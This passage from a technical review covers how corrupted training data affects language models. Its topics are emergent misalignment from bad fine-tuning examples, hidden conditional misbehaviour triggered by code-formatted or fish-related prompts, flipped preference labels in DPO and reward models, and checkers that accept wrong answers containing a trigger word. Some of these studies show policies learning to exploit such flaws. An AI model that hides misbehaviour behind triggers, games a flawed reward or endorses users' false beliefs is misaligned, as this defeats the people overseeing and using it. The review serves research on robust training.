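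The OpenAI team also mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were wrong, and it was mild. The feature associated with malicious characters was already more active at 5% incorrect answers, when no misaligned answers appeared in the tests.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that standard tests can miss misalignment in models trained on mixed data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as a Python string, a version trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.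 In another experiment, they trained a model on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The model behaved normally when asked about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that a still lower share of misaligned samples, 1%, was enough to produce dishonest behaviour when added to an ordinary fine-tuning task. The table shows how much the apparent threshold depends on the data and the test.

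| Study | Bad demonstrations | Rest of the data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | General questions | Misalignment from a 25% share |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | General questions | Mild misalignment from a 75% share |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Helpful conversations | General questions | Under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers at shares up to 90% |
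| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Helpful conversations | The same questions, answered as a Python string | Misalignment even at a 5% share |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Poisonous fish recipes | Safe recipes without fish | Questions that mention the sea or fish | Up to 8.7% of answers on three example questions at a 20% share |
| *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* | Misaligned samples | An ordinary fine-tuning task | Honesty | Dishonest behaviour at a 1% share |

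The effect of corrupted examples depends on which ones are in the training data, as well as on their share of it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They then estimated how much each example had contributed to this and retrained the model on reduced sets. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, even though the model was trained on fewer examples of bad advice.

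A random 5% of the examples, or about 295, was enough to match the effect of the full set. The rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% Paulo and colleagues chose. These smaller datasets consisted entirely of bad advice, so they do not show that a mixed dataset with 5% bad advice would have the same effect. The most influential examples also differed between models, which makes it harder to screen data for one model using another.

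Further training on good data may hide the problem without removing it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code still misbehaved on code-like prompts after 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first suggested that a few good examples could reverse the effect almost at once, but the fast reversal was largely due to a difference in length between responses in the good and bad datasets. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

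Low rates of misalignment are hard to interpret. *Position* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned models on strange but harmless preferences. A standard test classed 5.9% of coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Another team had reported 4.0% for a model trained on misaligned code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate also depends on the score thresholds researchers use to class an answer as misaligned. Small differences between studies therefore mean little.

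Most of these datasets repeat one kind of bad behaviour, so they resemble systematic error or deliberate corruption more than random noise. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only if the model became slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. The results are therefore weak evidence that scattered annotator mistakes would cause emergent misalignment.

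### Flipped labels in DPO

DPO minimises −log σ(m), where m is the reward margin that the policy implies for the recorded winner w over the loser l. This margin is β times the change in their log odds since the base policy. With p = σ(m) as the corresponding probability of the recorded choice, the derivative of the loss with respect to m is −(1 − p). The base policy stays fixed during training, so it drops out of the gradient:

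∇loss = −β(1 − p)(∇log π(w | x) − ∇log π(l | x))

Each update makes the recorded winner more probable relative to the loser, with a weight of 1 − p. At the start, the policy equals the base policy, so m is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. As the policy learns from the correct majority, the weights diverge. Suppose p reaches 0.95 on correctly labelled pairs and 0.05 on similar pairs with flipped labels. A flipped pair then has 19 times the weight of a correct one. If 10% of the pairs are flipped, they account for about 68% of the total weight.

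The flipped pairs bring the policy's confidence back down. In this example, their effect balances that of the correctly labelled pairs when the policy prefers the better response with probability 0.9, because the correctly labelled 90% of pairs then have a weight of 0.1 and the flipped 10% have a weight of 0.9. A reward model would learn the same reduced confidence from these labels. This balance depends on the policy treating similar pairs alike, but a large policy can instead memorise a flipped label. At β = 0.1, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 on a flipped pair means multiplying the odds of the worse response against the better one by about 3.5 billion. This factor is less extreme than it sounds because long responses have such small probabilities, but a single label can still move the policy a long way.

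*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) gives the exact change in the gradient from one flip for a log-linear policy, in which a response's log probability is a weighted sum of its features minus a normalising term. Let v be the winner's features minus the loser's. The pair contributes −β(1 − p)v to the gradient with the correct label and +βpv with the label flipped. The difference, βv, does not depend on p, so a flip changes the gradient by the same amount however confident the policy is. The change is largest for pairs whose responses have very different features. Its size cannot be used to identify wrong labels, because v has the same length whichever response is labelled the winner.

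In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how flipped labels affect plain DPO. They flipped labels depending on the lengths of the two responses, so the errors were systematic. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small open model. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the policy's implied reward ranked correctly. The win rate is how often another language model judged the trained policy's response better than that of the model before DPO, so a rate below 50% means that DPO made the responses worse.

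| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 67.0 | 98.9 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 60.1 | 93.5 | 34.1 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 56.4 | 83.5 | 30.0 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 64.7 | 73.3 | 21.1 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 26.9 |

In HH_Golden, the winning and losing responses are easy to tell apart. A policy that learned every recorded label, including the flipped ones, would rank about 80% of clean pairs correctly at a 20% flip rate and 60% at 40%. Plain DPO came close to both figures, so it corrected almost none of the error. The win rate fell much faster. With only 10% of labels flipped, the judge preferred the responses the model gave before DPO about two-thirds of the time.

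The results on UltraFeedback are less consistent, because accuracy fell almost to chance but the win rate recovered at the highest flip rates. The 0% row is not fully comparable with the others, because Xu and colleagues removed close calls from the dataset before flipping labels but kept them in the clean run. Larger models also lost accuracy on UltraFeedback. Between flip rates of 20% and 40%, accuracy dropped from 73.9% to 65.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.4% to 62.1% for Mistral-7B. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that DPO's quality declines steadily as more labels are flipped. Modified loss functions can recover much of the lost accuracy under some kinds of noise.

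### Wrong answers in the key

In mathematics and programming, developers can often use an answer key or a set of tests instead of a reward model. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The policy writes several responses to each question, and a program called a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each response with the others in its group:

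advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 responses match the key, each of the 4 has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and the rest less probable. If the key is wrong, the correct responses have negative advantages.

Two studies from 2025 suggested that corrupting the labels hardly matters. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on an answer key in which every answer was supposedly wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by up to 24 points and ended within 5% of the accuracy achieved with correct answers. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed, according to *Checking the Checkers*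 (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a review of 58 studies.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used. They examined 20 by hand and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and some answers were right but written in a different form. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to every problem, and software and a GPT-5 judge to find the supposedly wrong answers that matched one. They removed these matches, which made up 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers. Finally, they checked 100 examples by hand and found no mistakes by the judge.

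After training on this cleaned set of wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, 10.0 points lower on AIME competition problems, and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. The average drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. When half the answers were wrong, five algorithms intended to make training more stable or correct for errors still scored 3.1–7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct answers.

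Annotators' own mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning ordinary questions into database queries (Text2SQL). Five base models were 5.7–12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. They tested the models on a separately corrected benchmark, so errors in the test questions are unlikely to explain the gap.

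Shao and colleagues also assigned rewards at random, without an answer key. According to Gupta and Joshi, this improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, so correct answers hidden in the key cannot explain the gain. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or became worse. Qwen2.5-Math may have improved because it had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the model's technical report acknowledges possible contamination. Other researchers attribute the gains to details of the training algorithm or to the strength of the base model, and the question remains open. In any case, a higher score does not prove that the model learned anything from the rewards.

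### Why plausible mistakes do more harm

Training can reward a wrong answer in the key only if the policy produces it. If the policy gives that answer with probability a, the chance that at least one response in a group of 16 matches is 1 − (1 − a)¹⁶. This is 1.6% for an answer the policy gives once in a thousand attempts and 99.7% for one it gives 30% of the time. If none match, all the rewards and advantages are zero and the question has no effect on training. If the key contains a common mistake, nearly every group has some responses that match it, and training makes that mistake more common.

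Zhu and Kang's wrong answers originally came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they were training. Its average reward was 149% higher when it trained on these answers than on correct ones, because it already tended to give them. Its responses also became less varied and shorter, averaging 932 tokens (words or parts of words) on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 after training on correct answers. When given several attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

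Imitation, by contrast, pushes hardest on words to which the policy gives low probability. A single absurd demonstration can therefore have a strong effect, while the same answer in an answer key usually has none. Random answer keys can still do harm. When Zhu and Kang trained with them, accuracy ended 6.7–27.8 points below the base model's. One possible reason is that the update strongly reinforces a guess that happens to match the key. If only 1 response in 16 is rewarded, its advantage is 3.9.

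The damage also depends on the model and the task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports experiments that replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama deteriorated in both subjects once half the answers were replaced, as did Qwen on graph problems. Llama learned the wrong answers almost as quickly as the right ones, which suggests it was memorising them. These results are compatible with Zhu and Kang's, because a model can improve on its starting point and still learn less than it would have from correct answers.

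Some developers train without an answer key and reward whichever answer the policy gives most often. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), this helped at first, but performance then declined rapidly. The policy became more likely to repeat its wrong majority answers, which made the next round of labels less accurate. Excluding the questions with wrong labels stabilised training, so those labels were the main cause of the decline.

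### How accurate a checker has to be

A checker can also make mistakes when the key is right. Its true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct responses it accepts, and its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong responses it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the difference between them determines the direction of training:

J = TPR − FPR

The average reward is TPR for correct responses and FPR for wrong ones. GRPO subtracts the group mean from both and divides by the standard deviation s, so the gap between their average advantages is J/s. In the simplest case, with one type of correct response and one type of wrong response, the share of wrong responses, b, changes over time as

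db/dt = −η · (J/s) · b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, wrong responses gradually disappear. If it is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if it is negative, wrong responses take over. A checker that accepts 80% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, so training still moves the right way, but more slowly than with a perfect checker.

Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

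| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results changed direction around J = 0, as predicted. Accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same J. The theory also predicts that, for any positive J, enough training will reach the same final accuracy as training with a perfect checker. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it ended after two passes through the data, when the models trained with noisy rewards were still behind. The prediction assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, training settles at a share of wrong responses that depends on J, so more training alone may not make up for a poor checker.

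Training can go the wrong way on some questions even when the average J is good. If the key for a question is wrong, the checker accepts none of the correct responses and some of the wrong ones, so J is negative for that question. Suppose 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, and each wrong answer matches 30% of the policy's wrong responses to that question. If the checker is otherwise perfect and the policy does equally well on all questions, the average TPR is 0.9 and the average FPR is 0.03, giving a J of 0.87. Training still reinforces a mistake on one question in ten, unless what the policy learns from the other questions outweighs this effect.

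Gupta and Joshi attribute many of the conflicting results to differences in the type of error. Random reversals mostly slow learning, while wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes steadily reduce accuracy. But even random errors can do substantial harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is one of the studies that found more tolerance for errors. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of its groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0–4.7 points. A likely reason is that when all the responses in a group are correct, reversing every reward leaves them equal and has no effect, whereas reversing one makes that response look worse than the rest. Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions,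 although J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence for tolerance may not apply to other families.

The most damaging errors in the review are those that the policy can learn to trigger. In one set of arithmetic experiments, researchers altered a checker so that it accepted wrong answers containing a particular word. When the word was "python", the policy's first-attempt accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an unaltered checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it brought too little extra reward. The policy may rarely use a trigger at first, so the initial error rate can be low, but each reward for using it makes the next use more likely.

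## Reward models trained on corrupted preferences

When researchers randomly flip some of a reward model's training labels, its accuracy on unaltered pairs usually falls only slightly, but accuracy can stay high even when the model's scores have become worse.

### Accuracy after random flips

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and LMSYS, which contains votes from visitors to a chatbot comparison website. They started from four language models, ranging from the 350-million-parameter OPT to the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama2. When they flipped 30% of the labels, the reward models kept 79–95% of their peak accuracy. They conclude that flipping labels has little effect until 30–40% of them are flipped.

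These percentages are flattering because a model that guesses is right half the time. If a reward model is 70% accurate with clean labels and learns nothing at all from corrupted ones, it still keeps 71% of its accuracy. A stricter measure is how much of the accuracy above 50% survives. If C is the accuracy with clean labels and s is the share of it that the model keeps, then

share of above-chance accuracy kept = (sC − ½) / (C − ½) = 1 − (1 − s) · C / (C − ½)

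The loss grows by a factor of C / (C − ½), where C is clean accuracy. This factor is 3.5 when C is 70% and 2.7 when C is 80%. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage that Shen and colleagues report with 30% of labels flipped, followed by the percentage of above-chance accuracy kept if the clean model scored 70%.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
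| OPT-350m | 88.6 / 60 | 95.0 / 83 | 94.9 / 82 | 92.6 / 74 |
| TinyLlama-1B | 90.1 / 65 | 95.4 / 84 | 95.4 / 84 | 94.4 / 80 |
| Llama2-7B | 78.9 / 26 | 93.3 / 77 | 94.6 / 81 | 84.9 / 47 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 92.7 / 74 | 93.6 / 78 | 92.4 / 73 | 90.7 / 67 |

For HH-RLHF, 70% is a high estimate of accuracy with clean labels. *RewardBench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark for reward models, puts the accuracy ceiling on such datasets at 60–70% because annotators disagree. If Llama2-7B scored 65% with clean labels, it kept only 9% of its above-chance accuracy. Clean-label accuracy may be higher on the other datasets; if it was 80% on UltraFeedback, the models there kept 82–88% of their above-chance accuracy.

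The stricter measure, the share of above-chance accuracy, is also unaffected by random errors in the test labels, which pull every model's score toward 50% by the same factor. These errors inflate the simpler percentage because they bring the clean model's score closer to chance.

Existing errors may help explain why the added flips did so much damage on HH-RLHF. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, 6% in UltraFeedback and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. If these were true rates of random error, adding 30% flips would bring the total to 32% in UltraFeedback and 46% in HH-RLHF, close to the 50% at which labels carry no information. The 39% is probably too high, because Pan and colleagues' method labels each response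 separately, so a decent response that lost to a slightly better one can look mislabelled.

PKU-SafeRLHF has few flagged labels, yet Llama2-7B lost a lot of accuracy on it too. The size of the dataset may matter. At a flip rate of 30%, labels on closely matched pairs carry only about 16% as much information as clean ones, and this loss does more harm when a dataset has little repetition. Shen and colleagues found that models needed at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF to reach 95% of their full accuracy, while 10–25% of HH-RLHF was enough.

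Llama2-7B did worse than both smaller models on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, so model size does not explain the results. It may have memorised more of the flipped labels. The chat version did much better on HH-RLHF, but its training data already included part of that dataset.

*PaTaRM* (2025) reports a similar test on RewardBench. The best score of a standard reward model fell steadily as more labels were flipped, and reached chance at 50%. The paper also proposes a generative reward model, which writes an evaluation before giving a score. It did slightly better with 10–20% of labels flipped than with none. At 50%, its score dropped at first and then partly recovered, while a standard generative reward model collapsed. Labels flipped half the time carry no information, so the recovery must have come from what the model had learned earlier.

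### Smaller margins

Wu's experiments with flipped labels show that much can change while accuracy stays nearly the same. He trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. He flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, repeated each run with three to five seeds, and tested the models on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the preference labels were flipped, 2.5 points at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%. At 50% it was guessing, which gives 50% accuracy, so its accuracy without flipped labels was about 67%. It kept 95% of its above-chance accuracy at 10% flips, 86% at 20% and 74% at 30%.

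These figures understate how many rankings changed. DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean model when 10% of labels were flipped, and 20.4% differently when 30% were flipped. At 10%, accuracy fell by less than a point because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong while 5% went from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

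The average reward margin shrank much faster than accuracy. Wu fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the margin halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma-2. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margin, since it depends only on which response scores higher.

The random-flip formula implies that a model that fits the recorded preferences exactly would lose half its margin at 25% flips on close calls, and at 15% flips on pairs where 95% of careful annotators agree. DeBERTa's result is in this range, but the result for Gemma-2, the larger model, is above it. Gemma-2's margins therefore shrank less than the labels justified, perhaps because it was overconfident. Its higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that it filtered out more noise.

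Shen and colleagues saw the same shrinkage. As they flipped more labels, their models' predicted probability that the better response would win moved toward 50%. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, also fell. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, it dropped from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The noisy model was not necessarily more useful, because a model that gives every response a 50% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank responses.

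Smaller reward margins don't necessarily harm the final policy. If every margin halves, developers can halve the KL coefficient β, and the KL-penalised objective will have the same optimal policy. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which removes most of the effect of a uniform change. The policy gets worse when the useful part of the margin shrinks but other influences on the score don't.

### A growing preference for length

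Response length is one such influence. In Wu's experiments, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% of labels flipped, and 0.29 with 30%. At 50% it fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the responses, reached 0.39. The scores were by then very close together, but longer responses still tended to score higher.

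When labels are flipped half the time, a reward model cannot learn a preference for length from them except by chance, so the preference probably came from the network itself or its training. At lower flip rates, noise may weaken what the model learns about content more than what it learns about length, because length is easier to learn. Random label errors can then leave the reward model with a systematic error of the kind that further optimisation strengthens.

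Wu overstates the increase by comparing an ordinary correlation of 0.16 with a rank correlation of 0.39, which is a different measure. The ordinary correlation still nearly doubled as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 30%. These results come from one dataset and small models.

### Hard and easy pairs

The same number of flipped labels can do very different amounts of damage depending on which pairs are flipped. Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the highest reward margins in one experiment and the 30% with the lowest in another. Flipping the easy, high-margin pairs left the DeBERTa reward model largely intact, and it ranked 23% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Flipping the hard, low-margin pairs nearly destroyed its ability to rank responses. It ranked 40% of pairs differently, close to the 44% after flipping half of all labels at random. Gemma-2 showed the same pattern.

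Flipped labels do more harm on hard pairs than on easy ones, so an average flip rate would understate the damage if annotators make most of their mistakes on close calls. This is surprising because a flip on an easy pair contradicts a much stronger preference, so it should do more harm. Suppose careful annotators would choose the recorded winner 55% of the time in hard pairs and 95% of the time in easy ones. Flipping all the labels lowers the figure to 45% for hard pairs and 5% for easy ones.

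Wu's suggestion that closely matched pairs contribute more to what the model learns is an incomplete explanation. Training does give these pairs more weight once the model ranks the easy pairs correctly, but it gives even more weight to an easy pair with a flipped label.

Earlier work on HH-RLHF suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins of ten reward models and treated most labels in the lowest-margin tenth of the pairs as wrong. Reversing those labels reduced the harm they did. These lowest margins were negative, meaning that the models disagreed with the recorded labels. Wu describes his hard pairs only as those with the lowest margins, so they could be either close calls or pairs whose labels the models disagreed with. The contrast between hard and easy flips needs testing on other datasets before developers rely on it.

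### Choosing responses with a corrupted reward model

Wu also tested whether reward models trained on corrupted preferences lead to worse responses. He used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A version of Gemma wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model chose from groups of 1 to 64 responses, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the choices.

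Selection by the clean model raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%, where the corrupted model did no better than picking a response at random. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as N increased, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be larger than the highest of 8 even if all the numbers are random. Developers who watch only the reward model's scores would see steady improvement even though the responses were not getting better.

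Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the smaller gains came from changed rankings rather than smaller margins. The test measures agreement with the clean reward model, which may have its own errors, and doesn't show whether people would notice a difference. Wu also didn't run reinforcement learning, which can move a policy further than choosing among 64 responses can.

### Graded labels

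Annotators can also record how much better one response is than another. HelpSteer2, a public dataset, uses seven levels from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 for a tie. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to predict these levels. Their method learns cut-off points along the reward margin, so that a large margin corresponds to "much better" and a small one to "slightly better".

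One experiment tested the effect of noise by replacing a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels. This is milder than flipping the same share, because three of the seven levels still favour the original winner, three favour the loser and one is a tie. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of preferences, and it weakens the average preference as much as flipping 25% of the labels would.

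The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks for reward models. The fourth column gives each model's above-chance accuracy on RewardBench as a share of the clean model's.

| Labels replaced | Comparable flip rate | RewardBench | Above-chance accuracy kept | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3 | 100% | 65.4 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4 | 89% | 65.5 |
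| 50% | 25% | 75.7 | 75% | 62.9 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2 | 65% | 59.7 |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2 | 9% | 45.2 |

The 75% kept at a comparable flip rate of 25% is close to DeBERTa's result, even though the models, datasets and tests differ. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between tasks. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half the labels, accuracy on safety questions fell only from 89.7% to 87.8%. In a category of deliberately difficult chat comparisons, it fell from 72.8% to 63.6%, and at 75% replacement it was 54.8%, not far above chance. Once a policy writes good responses, its reward model mostly has to make difficult comparisons like these.

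In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level. Even when they did this to every label, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, slightly above the clean result. Each shift was equally likely to go up or down, although they call this noise systematic. A one-level shift also can't reverse a preference, since at worst it turns a slight preference into a tie. The test therefore gives no evidence that graded labels protect against an error such as a shared preference for length. Scores in this test ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% with no clear trend, so differences of a few points in the table above may also be due to chance.

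They tested only their own method with noisy labels, so the results can't show whether it tolerates noise better than the usual Bradley–Terry training.

### When a reward model needs fewer labels than DPO

A reward model protects the policy only if it filters out more error than DPO would. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that a reward model can learn more than DPO from the same number of labels, even when both methods could in principle learn the right answer.

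The reason is that a reward model scores a finished response, while a policy writes it one token at a time. Suppose a response consists of two tokens, a and b, and its reward is r₁(a) + r₂(a, b). A reward model can learn these two parts directly. DPO has to learn the best policy's probability for the first token, which also depends on what is likely to follow:

β · log(π(a) / π₀(a)) = r₁(a) + v(a) + constant

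v(a) = β · log E(exp(r₂(a, b) / β))

E is the average over second tokens b sampled from the base policy after a. The extra term v(a) depends on both the reward and the base policy, so it can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

Shi and colleagues study a case in which r₁ depends on only k out of d possible features. For example, annotators might care about accuracy and tone but not about hundreds of other properties. The error is the average squared difference between the true and learned reward margins on n training pairs. Ignoring constants, it is

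reward model: at most k · log(d) / n

DPO: at least d / n

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k · log(d) is about 69, so DPO's error is about 14 times as large as the reward model's. DPO has to estimate a value for every feature, most of which the reward model can leave out.

The smaller error requires a training method that uses at most k features, and finding the right ones is impractical when there are many candidates. For a more practical method, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error is at most √(k · log(d) / n). Their lower limit for DPO applies when n is at least about d², and in that range the practical method's guarantee is no better than d / n, though the method may do better than its guarantee. For a log-linear policy over whole responses, the two routes need the same number of labels.

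Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. When data was scarce, the reward models learned preferences better than DPO did, both for overall quality and for safety. The experiment did not add label noise, so it did not test whether a reward model's advantage over DPO grows with random noise. It may, because random flips should have a similar effect to having fewer labels.

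The available measurements don't settle whether training a separate reward model reduces the effect of label errors more than DPO does. With 30% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, the Pythia-1B policy that Xu and colleagues trained with DPO kept about 30% of its above-chance accuracy, while Shen and colleagues' reward models probably kept over 75%. But Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip by response length, which made the errors systematic and harder to filter out.

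### When the reward model is too simple

With unlimited data, the comparison depends on what each model can represent. Shi and colleagues analyse the possible cases, assuming that each method finds its best available solution.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best behaviour** | RLHF and DPO do equally well | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
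| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better | Either can do better |

A reward model that is too simple loses information that the policy could have used. For example, a reward model that can measure length and politeness but not correctness will fit the labels using only length and politeness, so the policy will never learn about correctness from its scores. DPO avoids this problem because it trains the policy directly on the labels. If instead the policy is too limited to behave perfectly, training it with an accurate reward model can produce the best behaviour it is capable of, while DPO may produce something worse.

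Developers sometimes use a reward model that is much smaller than the policy. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train the largest version of InstructGPT, which has 175 billion. This can be reasonable, because judging a finished response can be easier than writing one.

Shi and colleagues tested these cases by freezing parts of GPT-2 Large to limit what it could learn. They used an online version of DPO, which collects new preference labels on the policy's own responses during training. As predicted, RLHF did better with a limited policy and a perfect reward model, and DPO did better with a capable policy and a limited reward model. When both were limited, RLHF did worse than DPO, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. They suggest that a weak reward model also helps explain why DPO beat RLHF in one of Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments.

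If the reward model and the policy have exactly the same limits, RLHF and ordinary DPO do equally well. Online DPO can then beat both, because its labels cover the responses the policy has begun to produce.

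## How optimising against a learned reward magnifies systematic errors

A reward model that slightly overrates the wrong kind of response does no harm until something uses its scores. Training a policy to maximise those scores can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

### From a slight preference to a habit

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective shows why. Call it π*: the base policy multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divided by Z(x). Solving for r and substituting the result into the objective gives, for any policy π,

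E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. The divergence in it is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Now suppose that a user states a false belief, which the base policy endorses 20% of the time and corrects 80% of the time. When raters compare an endorsement with a correction, they prefer the endorsement 62% of the time and see no other differences in quality. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly gives endorsement a margin of log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. At an optimisation pressure of 4 (β = 0.25), the odds of endorsement rise by a factor of exp(4 × 0.49) = 7.1, from 0.25 to 1.77, so the policy now endorses the belief 64% of the time.

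A policy that imitated the winning responses would endorse only slightly more often than the base policy. If raters compare two random responses from the base policy, 4% of pairs contain two endorsements and 32% contain one, so an endorsement wins 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.62 = 24% of all pairs. Optimisation has magnified the error relative to both imitation and the share of labels that favour an endorsement.

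| Training | Endorsement if raters favour it 62 to 38 | Endorsement if raters favour correction 62 to 38 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 20% | 20% |
| Imitating the winners | 24% | 16% |
| Optimisation pressure 1 | 29% | 13% |
| Optimisation pressure 2 | 40% | 9% |
| Optimisation pressure 4 | 64% | 3% |
| Optimisation pressure 10 | 97% | 0.2% |

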